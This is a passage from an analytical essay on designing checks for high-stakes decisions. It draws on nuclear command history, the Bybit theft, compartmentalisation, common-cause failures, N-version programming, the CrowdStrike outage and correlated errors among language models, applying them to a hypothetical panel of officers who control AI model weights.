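2. Sensors looked for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, such as flashes, radiation and shock waves.
3. The system checked whether the links to the high command still worked.
4. If there were explosions and the links were dead, the power to launch passed to a few duty officers in a deep bunker.
5. If they decided to use it, they fired command rockets, which would radio launch orders to the surviving missiles as they flew over the country.

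Perimeter removed most of the benefit of killing the Soviet leaders. It also gave them a reason to wait when a warning was doubtful, because somebody could still retaliate if they died. But it gave a few officers control of the whole arsenal, and their only information might come from sensors. If an accidental explosion coincided with a communications failure, these officers' judgement would be the only safeguard. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so the system could reassure Soviet leaders but did little to deter an attack.

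### What happened on submarine B-59

On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American forces were hunting the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo. In the popular version, three officers had to agree to fire it, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused. Peace News also says the captain, Valentin Savitsky, needed the consent of the two other senior officers.

The evidence for that rule is weak. The best-known account, in Mozgovoi (2002), *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots*, comes from Vadim Orlov, who led the submarine's radio-intercept team. He recalled Savitsky shouting that they would "blast them now", then consulting Arkhipov and the political officer and deciding to surface. Savitsky's consulting them doesn't show that he needed their permission. The detailed reconstruction by the National Security Archive (2022) mentions no consent rule, and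 its summary of Arkhipov's 1997 talk includes the remark that a commander in war was certainly authorised to use his weapons.

The accounts also disagree about when the order to prepare the torpedo was given. According to Peace News, Orlov and two other officers from B-59 say it came before the submarine surfaced, but Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, placed it afterwards. In his version, American aircraft dazzled Savitsky with searchlights and fired near B-59. Savitsky thought war had begun and called for a dive and the nuclear torpedo, but a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He calmed Savitsky down, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

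None of these men saw the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his talk he avoided the subject of nuclear weapons and did not mention his own part. It is therefore fairly likely that Savitsky called for the torpedo and plausible that Arkhipov helped to stop him, but a formal veto is unproven. If Ketov is right, a short delay and a colleague who understood the signals were enough to stop Savitsky.

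### A second approver for a first strike

Almost nobody wants the president to need anyone else's approval to launch nuclear weapons when enemy missiles are already on their way. Before a first strike, though, the president usually has time to seek it. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require Congress to approve a first strike. Representative Scott Peters would have the secretary of defence certify to Congress that the order is valid and legal. The scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman would have the secretary of defence certify that the order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal, except "under conditions of enemy attack".

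The main argument for these proposals is that nobody can recall a missile, whereas a president who wrongly holds back can usually strike later. Officers must refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality would more likely lead to consultation and changes to the order than to refusal. Informal checks are worse. In 1974 the secretary of defence, James Schlesinger, worried by Nixon's behaviour, told officers to check any nuclear order with him or Henry Kissinger. General Mark Milley asked for something similar around the end of Donald Trump's first term, but Knight-Boyle notes that officers had no obligation to comply with either request. A country that wants a second approver should therefore require one by law.

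Opponents reply that the line between a first strike and a response to an imminent attack is hard to draw, and that officials might argue about it while missiles are in flight. Allies who rely on an American threat to use nuclear weapons first might trust it less. Giving unelected officials a veto over an elected president is also constitutionally awkward. Markey and Lieu's bill avoids this by giving the decision to Congress, but whether Congress can limit the president's power to launch is unresolved, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS*.

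Greg Weaver, a former Pentagon nuclear planner, told Knight-Boyle that he wasn't very worried about a president who goes mad on an ordinary day. He thought there was much less protection against an erratic president during a war. This is a problem for Betts and Waxman, because a conventional attack by the enemy might already have triggered their exception. Limiting the exception to nuclear attacks would help, but it would add delay in a conventional war that was going badly.

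A second approver may also be unreachable. If each official is unavailable 10% of the time, letting any one of three approve cuts the chance that no one can do so from 10% to 0.1%. But the president can then ask whichever of the three is most compliant. For a first strike, where delay is rarely fatal, one approver with a single named substitute looks safer.

Another approach is to create more time. William Perry, a former secretary of defence, and Tom Collina propose taking land-based missiles off alert and ending the option to launch on warning. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems often fail when crews turn them back on, and that two rivals might race to put their missiles back on alert in a crisis. Better equipment could in principle fix the guidance problem, but the risk of a race would remain.

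### Keeping a human in the decision

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use* reports that Pentagon policy already forbids removing humans from such decisions.

Congress may turn that policy into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The draft leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing nuclear targets. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to put strong limits in the final bill (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*).

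Such a ban leaves the decision to a person, but it doesn't give that person more time or better evidence. If software identifies the attack and recommends the response, a president with eight minutes may have little to do except agree. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for turning the broad principle of human control into operational safeguards.

### Emergency rules for the five officers

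The five officers who control the AI model's weights need emergency rules too. Suppose they use the weighted vote, in which a release needs four of the seven votes. At midnight a comparable model leaks, and outside researchers want the weights by morning to build defences. Neither D nor E, who have two votes each, answers the phone, so the minister's three officers, with one vote each, are one vote short.

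**Fixed succession** would fill the gap, but the choice of successor matters. If D's votes pass to the next officer on the list, A, the minister's officers have five votes and can release the weights alone, which gives the minister a reason to make sure that D can't be found. If D's votes pass to a substitute whom the court named in advance, the balance stays the same. Everyone must also know the order of succession. While Reagan was in surgery in 1981, his secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told reporters "I am in control here", although three people were ahead of him in the line.

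**Pre-authorised narrow actions** need fewer approvals because they can do less harm. For example, a rule might allow any one officer to let named researchers use the model inside the secure building for 24 hours, without copying the weights. The designer should check how often the triggering condition would be met in an ordinary year. If D and E are each unreachable 10% of the time, a rule that applies when either doesn't answer would be triggered on about 69 days a year, and a rule that requires both not to answer on about four. An officer could also trigger the first rule by failing to call one colleague, so an outside duty desk should make the calls.

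An **automatic safe state** takes effect without anyone deciding. The storage system could lock itself if too few officers check in each day, and reopen only after a normal vote. A saboteur could trigger the lock by cutting the officers' phone lines, but the weights would stay secret. Automatically releasing the weights if all five officers vanish would be disastrous, because a thief might kill the officers to get the weights. Perimeter could discourage an attack on the Soviet leaders because the attacker dreaded what would follow, but a thief would welcome the release.

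**Emergency powers that expire** work only if someone other than the holder decides whether to renew them. In the United States, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one over Iran every year since 1979. South Africa's constitution limits a state of emergency to 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, and every extension after the first needs 60% of the members. Any two officers with different appointers could extend the researchers' access for 72 hours, after which it would end unless it received the usual four votes. This power must not cover publishing the weights, because they would still be public when it expired.

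Review also has to be possible in practice. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, the National Assembly voted within three hours to lift it, but only because enough members got past the police and soldiers at the building. The people who review the officers' actions should therefore be able to meet somewhere the minister doesn't control.

Someone who gains no power from an emergency should be the one to declare it. Roman consuls named another man as dictator, normally for no more than six months. The US Constitution follows this principle only partly. If a president is unable to serve but won't admit it, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet must declare it together, even though the vice president then takes over. If the president disputes the declaration, Congress decides, which can take weeks.

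The minister is a poor choice for the officers because his appointees might gain from the relaxed rule. The national academy could keep a scientist on duty who would confirm that a rival model has leaked but have no vote on what happens next. A bribed scientist could enable nothing more than supervised access, but the researchers could still be kept out if the scientist were absent. A second duty scientist who could declare the emergency alone would make that less likely.

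## Who knows what: dividing and sharing information

The duty scientist who confirms a leak has no vote, but the officers can hardly ignore what she tells them at midnight. The analyst also has influence without a vote, and is a single point of failure because all five read the same summary.

### Formal and real authority

The analyst holds what *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) calls *real authority*, effective control over decisions, as distinct from *formal authority*, the right to decide. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often approve whatever their divisions propose. OpenAI's board described a similar problem in 2023, when it dismissed its chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it.

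In their basic model, a principal with formal authority and a subordinate, the agent, look for a project. All projects look alike at first, and some are bad enough that nobody wants to pick blindly. By making an effort, the principal learns what each project is worth with probability E, and the agent does so with probability e. If she learns, she picks her favourite, which is worth B to her. If only he learns, he proposes his own favourite, which is worth αB to her on average, where α is a number up to 1 that measures how far their interests agree. She approves it, because the alternative is no project at all. Her expected payoff is

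E × B + (1 − E) × e × αB − the cost of her effort.

The agent has real authority when he knows the facts and the principal doesn't, which happens with probability (1 − E) × e, where E is the principal's chance of learning the facts and e is the agent's. If the five officers learn the facts themselves 20% of the time and their analyst does 90% of the time, the analyst in effect decides 72% of cases. The officers decide 20%, and in the remaining 8% nobody knows enough to act.

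Checking more often gives an agent less reason to investigate, because the agent expects to be overruled more often. In the invented example below, α is 0.8, and the analyst's chance of learning the facts falls by as much as the officers' chance rises.

| Officers learn the facts | Analyst learns the facts | Analyst in effect decides | Value to the officers, before costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.80 B |
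| 25% | 75% | 56% | 0.70 B |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.70 B |
| 75% | 25% | 6% | 0.80 B |
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 0.91 B |

With these numbers, half-hearted checking is worse than none. However, the model is about finding good projects. Aghion and Tirole contrast this with looking for known kinds of wrongdoing, such as embezzlement, where more checking makes people behave better. The officers can therefore test the analyst's data for forgery as thoroughly as they like without discouraging honest work.

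The model also assumes that approving blindly is better than doing nothing, which is a bad assumption for dangerous weights. Aghion and Tirole discuss a variant in which one project would harm the principal. Even if she knows nothing, she can refuse to approve anything until the agent shows her evidence that rules out the harmful project. This works only if she can verify the evidence, so the agent's assurance that a project is safe shouldn't count.

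A principal can also let the agent act first and overrule him later. Aghion and Tirole call this *contingent delegation*, and their examples include impeaching a president and taking over a badly run company. She steps in only when the agent's decision would harm her more than overruling him would. If cancelling a contract costs $5 million, she will tolerate a $3 million mistake. Nobody can take back published weights, so the officers have to approve a release beforehand.

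Adding principals may not help. Suppose one officer who bore all the harm from a bad decision would check hard enough to learn the facts half the time. Now suppose five officers each bear a fifth of the harm, the burden of checking rises with the square of the effort, and the analyst works as hard as before. Together, the five learn the facts only about 32% of the time, because each leaves the work to the others. If the burden rises very steeply with effort, extra checkers do help, because each can do a little checking with little burden.

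Urgency also shifts real authority to the agent, since a principal with little time makes only a cursory check. Aghion and Tirole suggest, without working it out formally, that an agent with a self-serving project might submit it late for this reason. The officers therefore have reason to be suspicious of a request that arrives an hour before its deadline.

### The Bybit theft

On February 21, 2025, staff at the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit signed what looked like a routine transfer between the company's own accounts and lost about $1.5 billion. The money was in a *cold wallet*, whose keys stay offline. Moving it required signatures from three of six signers, according to Curvegrid's *The Bybit Safe Wallet Hack* (2025). American Banker reports that the chief executive, Ben Zhou, was due to sign last.

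The signers prepared and reviewed transactions on a website run by Safe, an outside supplier. The fullest official account comes from MSMT, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, in which 11 countries track violations of UN sanctions on North Korea. Together with the forensic reports, it gives this sequence:

1. In early February, the attackers sent malicious code to a developer at Safe. They probably posed as recruiters and presented it as a pre-employment test.
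2. The code gave them access to Safe's cloud account. They kept to the developer's working schedule to avoid notice, as The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) describes.
3. On February 19, they altered a file that Safe's website sent to its users' browsers. The forensic firm Sygnia found that the new code acted only on Bybit's wallet and one other address, probably the attackers' own (The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025)).
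4. When a Bybit signer approved the transfer, the code swapped in a different instruction just before the signature, then put the original details back.
5. The wallet checked the three signatures, found them valid and carried out the attackers' instruction. This replaced the program that controlled the wallet with one of theirs, and they emptied it within minutes.
6. Two minutes after the fatal transaction, they put clean code back on the website.

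Zhou logged on to approve the transfer, and half an hour later his finance chief told him about the theft (The Star's *A US$1.5bil hack* (2025)). The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) attributes the theft to North Korea. By September the thieves had cashed out everything.

Bybit (2025) stressed that two forensic firms had found no sign of intrusion into its systems. The company had an interest in saying so, but Safe also acknowledged that the attack came through its developer's machine. The account of the recruiters is less certain, because MSMT describes it only as likely.

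The signers could also check the transaction in their wallet software or on small signing devices, which can show what a signature will authorise, but a second display is of little use if nobody can read it. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reconstructs what the signers probably saw. Safe's website showed the intended transfer, while the wallets showed either long strings of code or too little to check. The most important difference was an operation type of 1 instead of 0, and even that had appeared in a legitimate transaction Bybit signed in January.

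Bybit had some warning. In July 2024, thieves took about $230 million from the Indian exchange WazirX, which required three signatures of its own and a fourth from its custody supplier. MSMT says investigators found no evidence of tampering on the three WazirX devices, and that researchers suspect the signers approved a different request from the one they meant to sign. If so, adding a signer from a second company didn't help. CSIS's *The ByBit Heist and the Future of U.S. Crypto Regulation* cites New York Times reporting that Bybit also kept using Safe after learning that it was incompatible with another of its security services. "I should have paid more attention on this area," Zhou said afterwards (Oman Observer (2025)).

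Requiring all six signatures wouldn't have saved the money, since all six people would have looked at the same website. Approvers therefore need separate sources of information, so that no single source informs a group large enough to approve. Under a three-of-six rule, at most two signers may rely on the same source, so the six need at least three sources. The five officers need four of seven votes for a release. A, B and C have three votes between them and can share an analyst, but D and E each need their own source.

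A source can also be a machine. Rivas and colleagues suggest a separate service that compares every transaction with a policy written in advance. With a policy of "transfers to our own accounts only", the service would have rejected the attackers' instruction, provided it could block transactions and nobody could alter the service through Safe's website. They also think Bybit should have used a simpler wallet that could only make transfers, because a screen can describe a transfer in plain words.

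### Need to know

Each new channel for sharing information adds people who could leak it. If every reader has an independent 1% chance of leaking a file in a given year, the chance of a leak that year is about 5% with five readers and 40% with fifty. This risk is the reason for using *compartments*, in which people see only what their own task requires.

Compartments usually follow job descriptions. David Brewer and Michael Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), proposed a rule that depends on what a person has already read. They had in mind consultants who advise competing companies:

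1. The system sorts files by company and puts competitors in the same conflict class, such as oil companies.
2. A new consultant may open any company's file.
3. Once she has read Oil Company A's file, she can still open it, as well as the file of a bank, but not the file of Oil Company B.
4. She may not write in the bank's file while she can read A's unsanitised information. Otherwise she could copy A's plans into it, and a colleague who advises both B and the bank could read them there.

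The rule requires at least as many consultants as the largest class has companies. If the officers' analysts had to study confidential tests from five competing AI companies, the office would need five analysts, and none of them could notice that all five companies' models had the same dangerous flaw.

### Need to share

American intelligence agencies missed a connection of this kind before September 11, 2001. The 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that the CIA had tracked Khalid al-Mihdhar to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Malaysia in January 2000 and knew that he had an American visa. In March the CIA learned that his companion, Nawaf al-Hazmi, had flown to Los Angeles. It didn't put either man on the watchlist until late August 2001, weeks before they helped hijack the plane that hit the Pentagon.

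An FBI agent in Phoenix warned in a July 2001 memo that Osama bin Laden might be sending students to American flight schools. In August, agents in Minneapolis arrested Zacarias Moussaoui, a flight student who worried them, but they hadn't seen the Phoenix memo. That month, an FBI analyst told an agent on the criminal side that he couldn't join the search for Mihdhar because rules separated intelligence from criminal cases. The Commission concluded that the people involved had misunderstood the rules, which would have let him take part. When people are unsure whether they may share something, they tend not to, so restrictions can block more sharing than anyone intended.

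The 9/11 Commission blamed a need-to-know culture in which agencies punished people for disclosing too much but not for sharing too little, and it wanted agencies to reward sharing. But clues are much easier to connect in hindsight, so wider sharing might not have stopped the attacks. Wider sharing can also lead to leaks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army analyst, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables from a network open to a very large number of government users and gave them to WikiLeaks.

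The better policy depends on the threat model. Compartments make sense for information that is harmful as soon as one adversary has it, such as model weights, while sharing is better for scattered clues that mean little separately, such as odd results from safety tests.

### Compartments that hide abuse

Restricting access to information also protects whoever controls the access list from scrutiny. In October 2001, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the National Security Agency to collect certain communications, including some of Americans' international calls and emails, without the usual court orders. The White House tightly controlled who knew about the programme. Five inspectors general reported in 2009 that, at first, only one Justice Department lawyer, John Yoo, had assessed its legality, and that nobody else in his office had clearance to review his work.

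Yoo left in 2003. The lawyers who then gained access found serious flaws in his analysis, and in March 2004 James Comey, the acting attorney general, refused to certify the programme as legal. Bush renewed it anyway, but changed it after Comey and other senior officials prepared to resign.

The Justice Department had a veto from the start, but the people who could have used it didn't know the programme existed. The department objected within a year of a second lawyer seeing the programme. The people who run a secret activity therefore shouldn't choose everyone who learns of it. At least one person who can stop it should have a right of access that comes with their office.

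### Sharing some of the facts with some of the people

The 9/11 Commission suggested that agencies first write each report in its most shareable form, without the details that could expose a source. Anyone who needed more could ask for it, and the system would record the request. This lets many people see a warning while few learn its source, but the agency still decides what goes into the shareable version.

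**Tamper-evident public logs** make it hard to rewrite history. Certificate Transparency, which engineers at Google designed, applies this idea to the certificates that tell a browser it has reached the real website. In 2011, intruders at DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates, had created false ones for Google and other sites, and somebody used the Google one to spy on people in Iran. The log works as follows:

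1. Before issuing a certificate, the company submits it to public logs that other organisations may run.
2. Each log's operator returns a signed promise to add it within a set time, usually a day.
3. The operator computes a short fingerprint of every entry, then a fingerprint of each pair of fingerprints, and so on up to a single one at the top. Altering any old entry would change the top fingerprint.
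4. Major browsers reject certificates that come without such promises.
5. Website owners watch the logs for certificates that they never asked for.

Proving that an entry is in a log of a billion entries takes only about 30 fingerprints, or less than a kilobyte. The log makes a false certificate hard to hide but doesn't prevent one, and it helps only if somebody is looking. A dishonest operator could show different logs to different people, so the watchers have to compare the top fingerprints they receive.

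The officers could publish fingerprints of their evidence and votes without publishing either. A vote can only be yes or no, so an outsider could fingerprint both words and see which one matched. To prevent this, the system would have to add a long random number to each vote before fingerprinting it.

**Auditors with full access** can check whether the original entries in a log were true, which the log alone can't show. The auditor should choose which records to examine, because a guilty office would offer the clean ones. She then writes a full report for a few cleared readers and a redacted one for the public. An office that can delete whatever it likes will be tempted to delete what embarrasses it, so it should have to cite a listed ground for each deletion, such as details that would help a thief. A judge could settle disputes. The public version should show how much is missing and on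 which grounds. The inspectors general did something like this in 2009, when they published an unclassified summary and kept the full report classified.

**Protected channels for whistleblowers** let employees report problems between audits. Under American law, an intelligence employee with an urgent concern can go to an inspector general, who passes credible complaints to the head of the agency. The agency head then has seven days to forward them to Congress. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence, on advice from the Justice Department, held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. That September the inspector general told the congressional intelligence committees that the complaint existed, and they received it later that month. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following year. Protection therefore has to cover the person who receives a complaint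 as well as the person who makes it. A dated receipt, with a fingerprint in the public log, would also let the employee prove later what she had reported and when.

A report is harder to bury if it goes to two recipients who have no common superior. If each has an independent 20% chance of suppressing it, both will do so only 4% of the time. But if both answer to a minister who would order them to suppress it 20% of the time, adding the second recipient doesn't reduce that risk. Before the Challenger launch, a project manager kept the engineers' objections from his superiors. A copy sent to a safety office outside his chain of command would have bypassed him. However, a second recipient might also leak the report. If each has a 5% chance of leaking it, the total risk rises from 5% to almost 10%, which seems worth accepting for reports of serious wrongdoing but not for routine paperwork.

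### An access table for the five officers

The designer can now write down who sees what when the officers vote on a release.

| Who | Evidence | Proposal | Votes | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | Test results and the analyst's summary | Exact command, on the first supplier's screen | Own vote and the total | Everything except others' votes |
| D | Test results and a review by the court's expert | Same command, on a second supplier's screen | Own vote and the total | Everything except others' votes |
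| E | Test results and a review by the legislature's expert | Same command, on a third supplier's screen | Own vote and the total | Everything except others' votes |
| Analyst and experts | Test results | Draft text | Total | Entries on their own work |
| Administrator | None | Exact command | Whether the approvals are sufficient | Can add entries but not change them |
| Auditor | Everything | Everything | Every vote | Everything |
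| Minister, court and legislature | Summary without details that would help a thief | Purpose and risks | Total | Fingerprints and dates |
| Public | Redacted audit findings | Type of action, after the vote | Outcome | Fingerprints and dates |

The two experts should rerun some of the tests themselves. Otherwise, one person who falsified the results could still mislead all five officers. The separate screens guard against a theft like the one at Bybit, and any officer who sees a different command than her colleagues see should be able to pause the release while someone finds out why.

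The officers don't see each other's votes, because otherwise A could tell the minister how D had voted. A unanimous result still reveals everyone's vote. An officer who has the random number behind her vote's fingerprint can check that the log recorded her vote correctly, but a blackmailer can demand the same number as proof that she obeyed. If the designer worries more about threats to the officers than about tampering with the log, only the auditor should have the numbers.

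## When separate safeguards fail together

The officers' separate screens and experts protect them only if they don't all fail at once. Two safeguards are *separate* if they use different parts, people or premises. They are *independent* if the failure of one doesn't change the chance that the other fails. In symbols, P(A | B) = P(A), where P(A) is the chance that A fails and P(A | B) is the chance that A fails given that B has failed. A designer can multiply the two failure probabilities to get the chance that both fail only if the safeguards are independent.

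The DC-10 airliner had three separate hydraulic systems to move its control surfaces. If each failed independently on one flight in 1,000 (an invented figure), all three would fail together on one flight in a billion. But their lines ran close together in the tail, and in 1989 the tail engine broke apart and its debris disabled all three systems. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) uses the DC-10's hydraulic lines as an example of a *common cause*, one event or influence that makes several nodes fail together.

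### The beta-factor model

Reliability engineers often allow for common causes with the *beta-factor model*. They assume that a fraction β of each node's failure probability p comes from a cause that hits every node at once, and that the rest is independent. Under a k-of-n rule, the chance of wrongful action is then

βp + (1 − βp) × Q,

where Q is the chance that an adversary captures at least k of the n nodes separately, each with probability (1 − β)p.

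The earlier figures for the five officers assumed a 5% chance of capture each, all of it independent. Suppose instead that a tenth of that chance is shared, perhaps because one firm issues everybody's credentials. The shared cause then has a probability of 0.5%, and each officer has a separate 4.5% chance of capture. Under a three-of-five rule, the chance of wrongful release is

0.005 + 0.995 × (10 × 0.045³ × 0.955² + 5 × 0.045⁴ × 0.955 + 0.045⁵) ≈ 0.0058, or 0.58%.

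| Approvals needed | Wrongful release, all capture independent | Wrongful release, one tenth shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 21.0% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.58% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.50% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 0.50% |

Requiring more than three approvals barely reduces the risk of capture. Even if a hundred officers had to agree, the risk would still be 0.50%, because the shared cause would capture all of them. Each added approval also makes paralysis more likely. If each officer is absent 10% of the time, and a tenth of that absence has a shared cause, moving from three required approvals to five raises the chance of paralysis from 1.6% to 38%.

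It is better to reduce what the officers share. Halving the shared part from a tenth to a twentieth lowers the risk under the three-of-five rule to 0.35%, which is less than the risk under unanimity when the shared part stays at a tenth.

The model is crude, since many common causes affect only some of the nodes. For example, a minister who appointed three officers may control only those three. Nobody has good data on how often one influence corrupts several officials, so the figure of one tenth is a guess. Still, any plausible guess is better than the zero a designer assumes when she multiplies the probabilities.

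### Twenty-seven versions of one program

People who never meet and share no equipment can still make the same mistake. Engineers relied on teams failing independently when they used *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority decides the output. The Airbus A310 used two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps. On the railways around Gothenburg, signals turned red if two such programs disagreed. That is a safe response to disagreement, but comparing the programs can't reveal a mistake they both make.

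In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two American universities, 3,000 miles apart, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 tests before the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random cases. The researchers checked the answers against another version that had already been through several million tests.

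The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when only about 126 would be expected if their failures were independent. Three or more failed together on 704 cases, when less than one would be expected. Eight programs failed together on two cases.

Many of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in exact mathematics but not when a computer rounds. More than one forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. The common faults involved programs from both universities, so having the same teachers doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others and lead different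 people to make the same mistakes.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students objected that the experiment used a casual process and too little testing. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults beforehand. In one of their own studies, they found only one identical pair among 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

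In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' experiments that had published failure rates. They added that the critics had counted identical faults, but different faults can also make programs fail on the same case, and a vote can then go wrong. Their best evidence was Eckhardt and colleagues' *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA study of 20 programs from four universities, which also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. John Kelly, one of the critics, worked on that study.

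Knight and Leveson make the stronger case, though all these programs were small and written by students. They never claimed that voting was useless. According to their reply, the average program in their experiment failed about 700 times in a million cases, while the average group of three, deciding by majority, failed about 40 times. That is a large improvement. But if the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed about once in a million cases, so anyone who assumed independence would have thought the system roughly 40 times safer than it was.

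### How adding a safeguard can make things worse

In these experiments, extra versions helped less than expected. Scott Sagan went further in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). Many experts had called for more guards at nuclear facilities after the attacks of September 11, 2001, but Sagan warned that adding guards could make the facilities less secure. He described three ways redundancy can backfire.

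Adding a component can create a new way for the whole system to fail. One of Sagan's examples, repeated in Institutional Investor's *Fail safe operations failing to be safe*, is the extra aircraft engine. Suppose an aircraft can fly on one engine, and on each flight an engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping without exploding and a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding and destroying the aircraft. With one engine, the aircraft crashes on about 1,010 flights in a million. A second engine cuts this to about 21, but a third raises it to about 30, because it adds another explosion risk when the risk of losing all power is already almost gone.

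Guards can be dangerous in the same way, because each added guard raises the chance that one of them is working for the attackers. In 1984, two of Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites her security unit as a case of misplaced trust in an elite staff, because Sikh bodyguards were not removed from it after her crackdown on Sikh separatists.

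Safeguards can fail together when the people responsible for them rely on one another, which Sagan calls *social shirking*. In April 1994 two American fighter pilots shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The second pilot was supposed to confirm what the first had seen, but he couldn't get a clear view and reported only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them.

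**A safeguard can encourage risk-taking.** Sagan calls this *overcompensation*. If the five officers miss 10% of reckless proposals and a sixth officer would cut that to 5%, the analyst may feel free to send them more doubtful proposals. The benefit disappears if she sends twice as many reckless ones, and if she sends three times as many, more get through than before the sixth officer was added.

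Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, agreed that these effects exist but doubted their strength. In Sagan's model of shirking, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each guard who joins takes 15 percentage points off everybody's effectiveness. Bunn tried milder versions, in which each new guard makes the others 15% or 5% less effective than they were. If the force succeeds whenever at least one guard does, the results are:

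| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each becomes 15% less effective | Each becomes 5% less effective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

A small change in the assumption determines whether adding a sixth guard is disastrous or harmless, and Bunn found no public data that could settle the question. He added that extra guards can also strengthen each other. Guards at some American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outgunned, so a larger force might be more willing to fight. One traitor among twenty also matters less in a battle than one among five, and a larger force can apply the two-person rule wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe. He recommended using mock attacks to measure how performance changes with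 the number of guards.

Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated all three effects in a simple security system. Common failures and shirking could each make extra guards counterproductive, but overcompensation alone didn't. This is evidence about what Sagan's reasoning implies when written as equations, not about how real guards behave. Still, it suggests that the officers' designer should worry first about what her safeguards have in common and who relies on whom.

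### The CrowdStrike outage

A shared supplier can bring down otherwise unrelated organisations. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers, and more than 8 million Windows computers began restarting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The outage hit airlines, banks and health services. A hospital with two data centres in different cities could have lost both if they ran the same CrowdStrike software on Windows.

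CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a small error in the company's software, which compares activity on a computer with patterns that suggest an attack. One kind of pattern had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values. The July update was the first to check the 21st field, which made the program read past the end of its list. Because the program ran in the kernel, the core of the operating system, the error crashed Windows.

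Several checks should have caught this:

1. The tool that built the software didn't compare the number of fields with the number of values.
2. In the automated tests, the twenty-first field always contained a wildcard, which matches anything, so the program never had to look at the missing value.
3. The first several patterns that CrowdStrike sent to customers also had a wildcard there, so their success proved nothing about that field.
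4. The program that validated each update assumed that the software would supply 21 values.

Tests with a wildcard in that field would not have exposed the error, however many were run, so counting these checks might have given an engineer false confidence. The last safeguard would have been a staged rollout, in which a few computers receive an update before the rest, but CrowdStrike hadn't used one for this kind of update. If the company had sent the update to 1% of the affected machines and then stopped, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of 8 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced staged rollouts, let customers choose when to take such updates, and hired two outside firms to review its code.

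Linux and Mac computers didn't use the faulty file and kept working (CrowdStrike's *Technical Details*). A hospital that ran its emergency systems on either would have kept some services running. But using two suppliers prevents a complete shutdown only if each supplier's systems can do the job alone. It can also make theft easier, because a thief who breaks into either supplier's software gets any patient records kept on both systems.

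### AI models that make the same mistakes

Writing several versions of a program used to be expensive. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) notes that language models have made it cheap, and that people are experimenting with it again. Companies also use one model to check another's work, and both practices depend on different models making different mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models make the same mistakes, using two collections of multiple-choice answers and a set of job applications, with more than 350 models in total. In one collection, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In the other collection, which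 covered 349 models and usually had more options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

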